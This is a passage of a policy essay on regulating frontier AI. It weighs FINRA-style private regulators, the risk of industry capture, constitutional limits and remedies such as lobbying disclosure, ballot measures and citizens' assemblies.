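If a president can dismiss the head of any public regulator, a private one becomes more attractive. The template is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which writes and enforces rules for American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision. Brokers must join and fund it. Thomas proposed a similar body for frontier AI in April 2026. Google published its own proposal in June, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made one in July.

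The Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, reports that Hassabis wanted a board of independent technical experts and tests for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological threats. According to Nguyen and colleagues, Google's proposal would have companies submit models up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling in the United States.

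Thomas has the most detailed plan for keeping such a body honest. Independent members would outnumber industry members on its board, as they do 12 to 10 at FINRA, and only the board could remove them. A charge on companies that supply computing power would fund the body, so no single developer could threaten to withhold its money. If the body failed to write an adequate rule by a deadline, its government supervisor could write one instead. Developers would also have a reason to support enforcement, since each would want its rivals inspected.

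One of these safeguards could favour industry. A candidate for an independent seat would need majorities among both the industry and the independent members. Thomas wants this so that companies will respect the board, but it would also let them reject anyone they expected to be strict. In the example, voters would lose influence and industry would gain a formal vote.

Industry money is another worry. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid for credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. They would let companies pay for shared testing equipment, but would allow only neutral sources to fund decisions about what counts as safe. They also warn that independent board members can develop conflicts of interest over time, even if their number on the board stays the same.

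The Constitution also limits how independent a private regulator can be. The Washington Legal Foundation, which campaigns for free enterprise, objects that FINRA enforces federal law without any properly appointed officers (WLF 2026). Courts generally let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. The more power an AI body had to block a model, the more closely a government agency would have to supervise it, and after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president controls that agency. Private status can therefore protect the people who write the rules, but it can't stop a president's appointees from refusing to approve those rules.

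Securities regulation has gone through something similar. *Congress Cannot Copy and Paste FINRA into AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how Congress let stock exchanges largely govern themselves in 1934, with the SEC ready to intervene. In 1975, after gaps had appeared in the exchanges' self-regulation, Congress gave the SEC more power to review and change their rules. More recently, an appeals court found that FINRA probably could not use a fast procedure to expel a firm before the SEC reviewed the case. Frazier thinks such supervision gradually brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid.

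Frazier prefers several smaller bodies, each supervised by an agency that knows the subject, with a common minimum standard. One might test for hacking risks and another for biological risks, while the government would still decide whether to block a model. This would make it harder for companies to capture all of AI regulation. But Frazier acknowledges that a developer might look for the most lenient body. A danger that no body was assigned, such as a model escaping its developer's control, could also go untested.

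Others propose that private bodies compete for customers. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that developers volunteer for oversight by a licensed private body and receive protection from some lawsuits in return. Ball argues that a central government regulator would be worse for practical and political reasons. AI Frontiers reports that Connecticut has created a trial that lets the state approve up to five such bodies, and that the FRONTIER Act would require the largest developers to hire licensed auditors. Under most of these plans the developer chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor that fails too many models may lose its customers.

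Not all supporters of private regulation think it is enough. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that it can be part of AI regulation but never the whole, and warns against a system that benefits a few established companies. This could happen because, according to Callander, the first companies in a market also gain political power first, and can use it to lobby for standards that suit their own technology and keep newer rivals out. A membership body run partly by today's leading developers would make that lobbying easier.

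The Washington Examiner's *Trump's FINRA for AI sounds odd* (2026) endorsed the idea, though a year earlier the Examiner had published a case for abolishing FINRA and similar bodies as unaccountable. By then the plan was in trouble. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order to create a self-regulatory body, but Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, wrote in late August that progress had reportedly stalled.

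On 29 September, the White House announced a much weaker measure, a one-page accord signed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. It calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. President Trump called it "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Dario Amodei of Anthropic described it as only a start, while David Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but enforcement was still an open question (Gold and Talcott, 2026, *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*).

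The accord keeps AI rules away from voters and Congress and leaves the companies to carry them out. It is also a weak commitment, because a company that broke it would risk some embarrassment but no specified penalty. Of all the arrangements available in 2026, it comes closest to the danger implied by the inference.

### Remedies that target elites

A government that thinks industry has too much influence could reduce that influence directly instead of insulating the regulator. In the example, halving industry's weight while voters keep theirs would raise strictness from 4.4 to about 5.4, as would doubling voters' weight. Either change would give a slightly better result than the insulated regulator's 5.25, and neither would require a mandate.

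The advantage depends on voters continuing to want strict rules. If they came to want a strictness of only 3, actual strictness would fall to about 2.6 under either of these remedies, compared with 4.6 under the insulated regulator. The choice therefore depends partly on whether companies keeping their present influence seems a greater risk than voters turning against the rules.

The table compares five remedies with decisions that governments have already made. The judgments in it are rough, because nobody can rerun those decisions.

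| Remedy | Where it might have helped | Where it would have done little |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller disclosure of lobbying | Britain's delayed bill, where the reported reasons came from anonymous sources | California's vetoed bill, where companies lobbied in open letters |
| Limits on campaign money | The New York primary, where outside spending passed $40 million | Britain, which already caps parties' election spending |
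| Public votes on changes to a rule | Colorado's replacement of its AI Act | The repeal of Biden's order, since the United States has no national referendums |
| Protecting states' authority | The attempts to override state AI laws in 2025 | California's veto and Colorado's replacement, which were the states' own decisions |
| Citizens' assemblies | Britain's delayed bill, by keeping the promise in the news | The Pentagon's demands on Anthropic, which moved too fast |

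Disclosure is the easiest of these remedies to introduce. The US could require companies to state on lobbying forms which rule they wanted changed and how, and British ministers could publish what they discussed at meetings as well as who attended. Such records would help most with technical changes that journalists would otherwise miss. But they only matter if people read them and care about what they show. Campaign groups documented lobbying over the EU's AI Act in great detail, and the EU still postponed the rules.

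Limits on campaign money would address politicians' fear of AI super PACs more directly than insulation from elections would. But since *Citizens United* in 2010, American courts have not let the government cap what companies and other groups spend independently of candidates. Governments can still match small donations with public money, as New York City does, which makes candidates less dependent on wealthy donors. Matching funds would not stop a hostile group from spending millions against a legislator who wrote a safety bill.

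Callander suggests shaping the industry's structure instead. Political influence comes from money, jobs, public sympathy and well-placed supporters, and a company with all of these is much harder to regulate than one with only money. Regulators could keep the richest parts of the industry separate from the parts that employ many people. They could also encourage competition, so that companies lobby against each other and reveal what they know. Something like this has already happened, since Anthropic helped fund the opposition to a network that OpenAI's president had funded. Thomas's private regulator might reverse this competition, because it would need an exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety.

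A public vote can protect a rule from politicians without protecting it from voters. In 2020, Californians passed Proposition 24, a privacy law that legislators may amend only in ways that further its purpose. A similar law for frontier AI would be insulated in the usual sense, but voters would have more control over it than before, so the inference's third step is false for this kind of insulation.

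Companies can use the same method. Also in 2020, Uber, Lyft and other companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which exempted them from treating their drivers as employees. Californians passed it, and its text required a seven-eighths vote in each house of the legislature for any amendment. An AI company with enough money could try to protect a lax rule in the same way. The votes on data centres suggest that it would struggle at present, but those votes were local, and advertising would have more influence in a statewide campaign on the technical details of model testing.

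Leaving authority with the states makes safety rules harder to relax because companies have to persuade many governments instead of one. States can also create regulators with protected terms if their own constitutions allow it, since *Trump v. Slaughter* concerns the federal government. The disadvantages are conflicting rules, uneven expertise and pressure from Washington. A strict state also can't do much about a dangerous model that a developer trains elsewhere and keeps for its own use.

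Citizens' assemblies may deal best with the worry that voters want the wrong rules. In an assembly, ordinary people chosen by lot hear evidence from several sides and then make recommendations. In the Maryland surveys, support for testing AI stayed high after people read arguments against it, so an assembly would probably still favour strict rules. It would also have time to distinguish frontier models from data centres. Lobbyists would struggle to cultivate its members because they serve only once. However, whoever chose the experts and wrote the briefings would have a lot of influence.

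Most citizens' assemblies can only advise. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals of a 150-member climate convention "without filter", then rejected some of them, and his government weakened others. Ireland gave its assembly's work more force by holding a referendum in 2018 after the assembly recommended changing the constitution on abortion. About two-thirds of voters approved the change. An assembly on AI could follow the same route where the law allows referendums. Elsewhere, a legislature could at least require ministers to get an assembly's opinion before they relax a frontier safety rule, and to explain publicly any disagreement with it.
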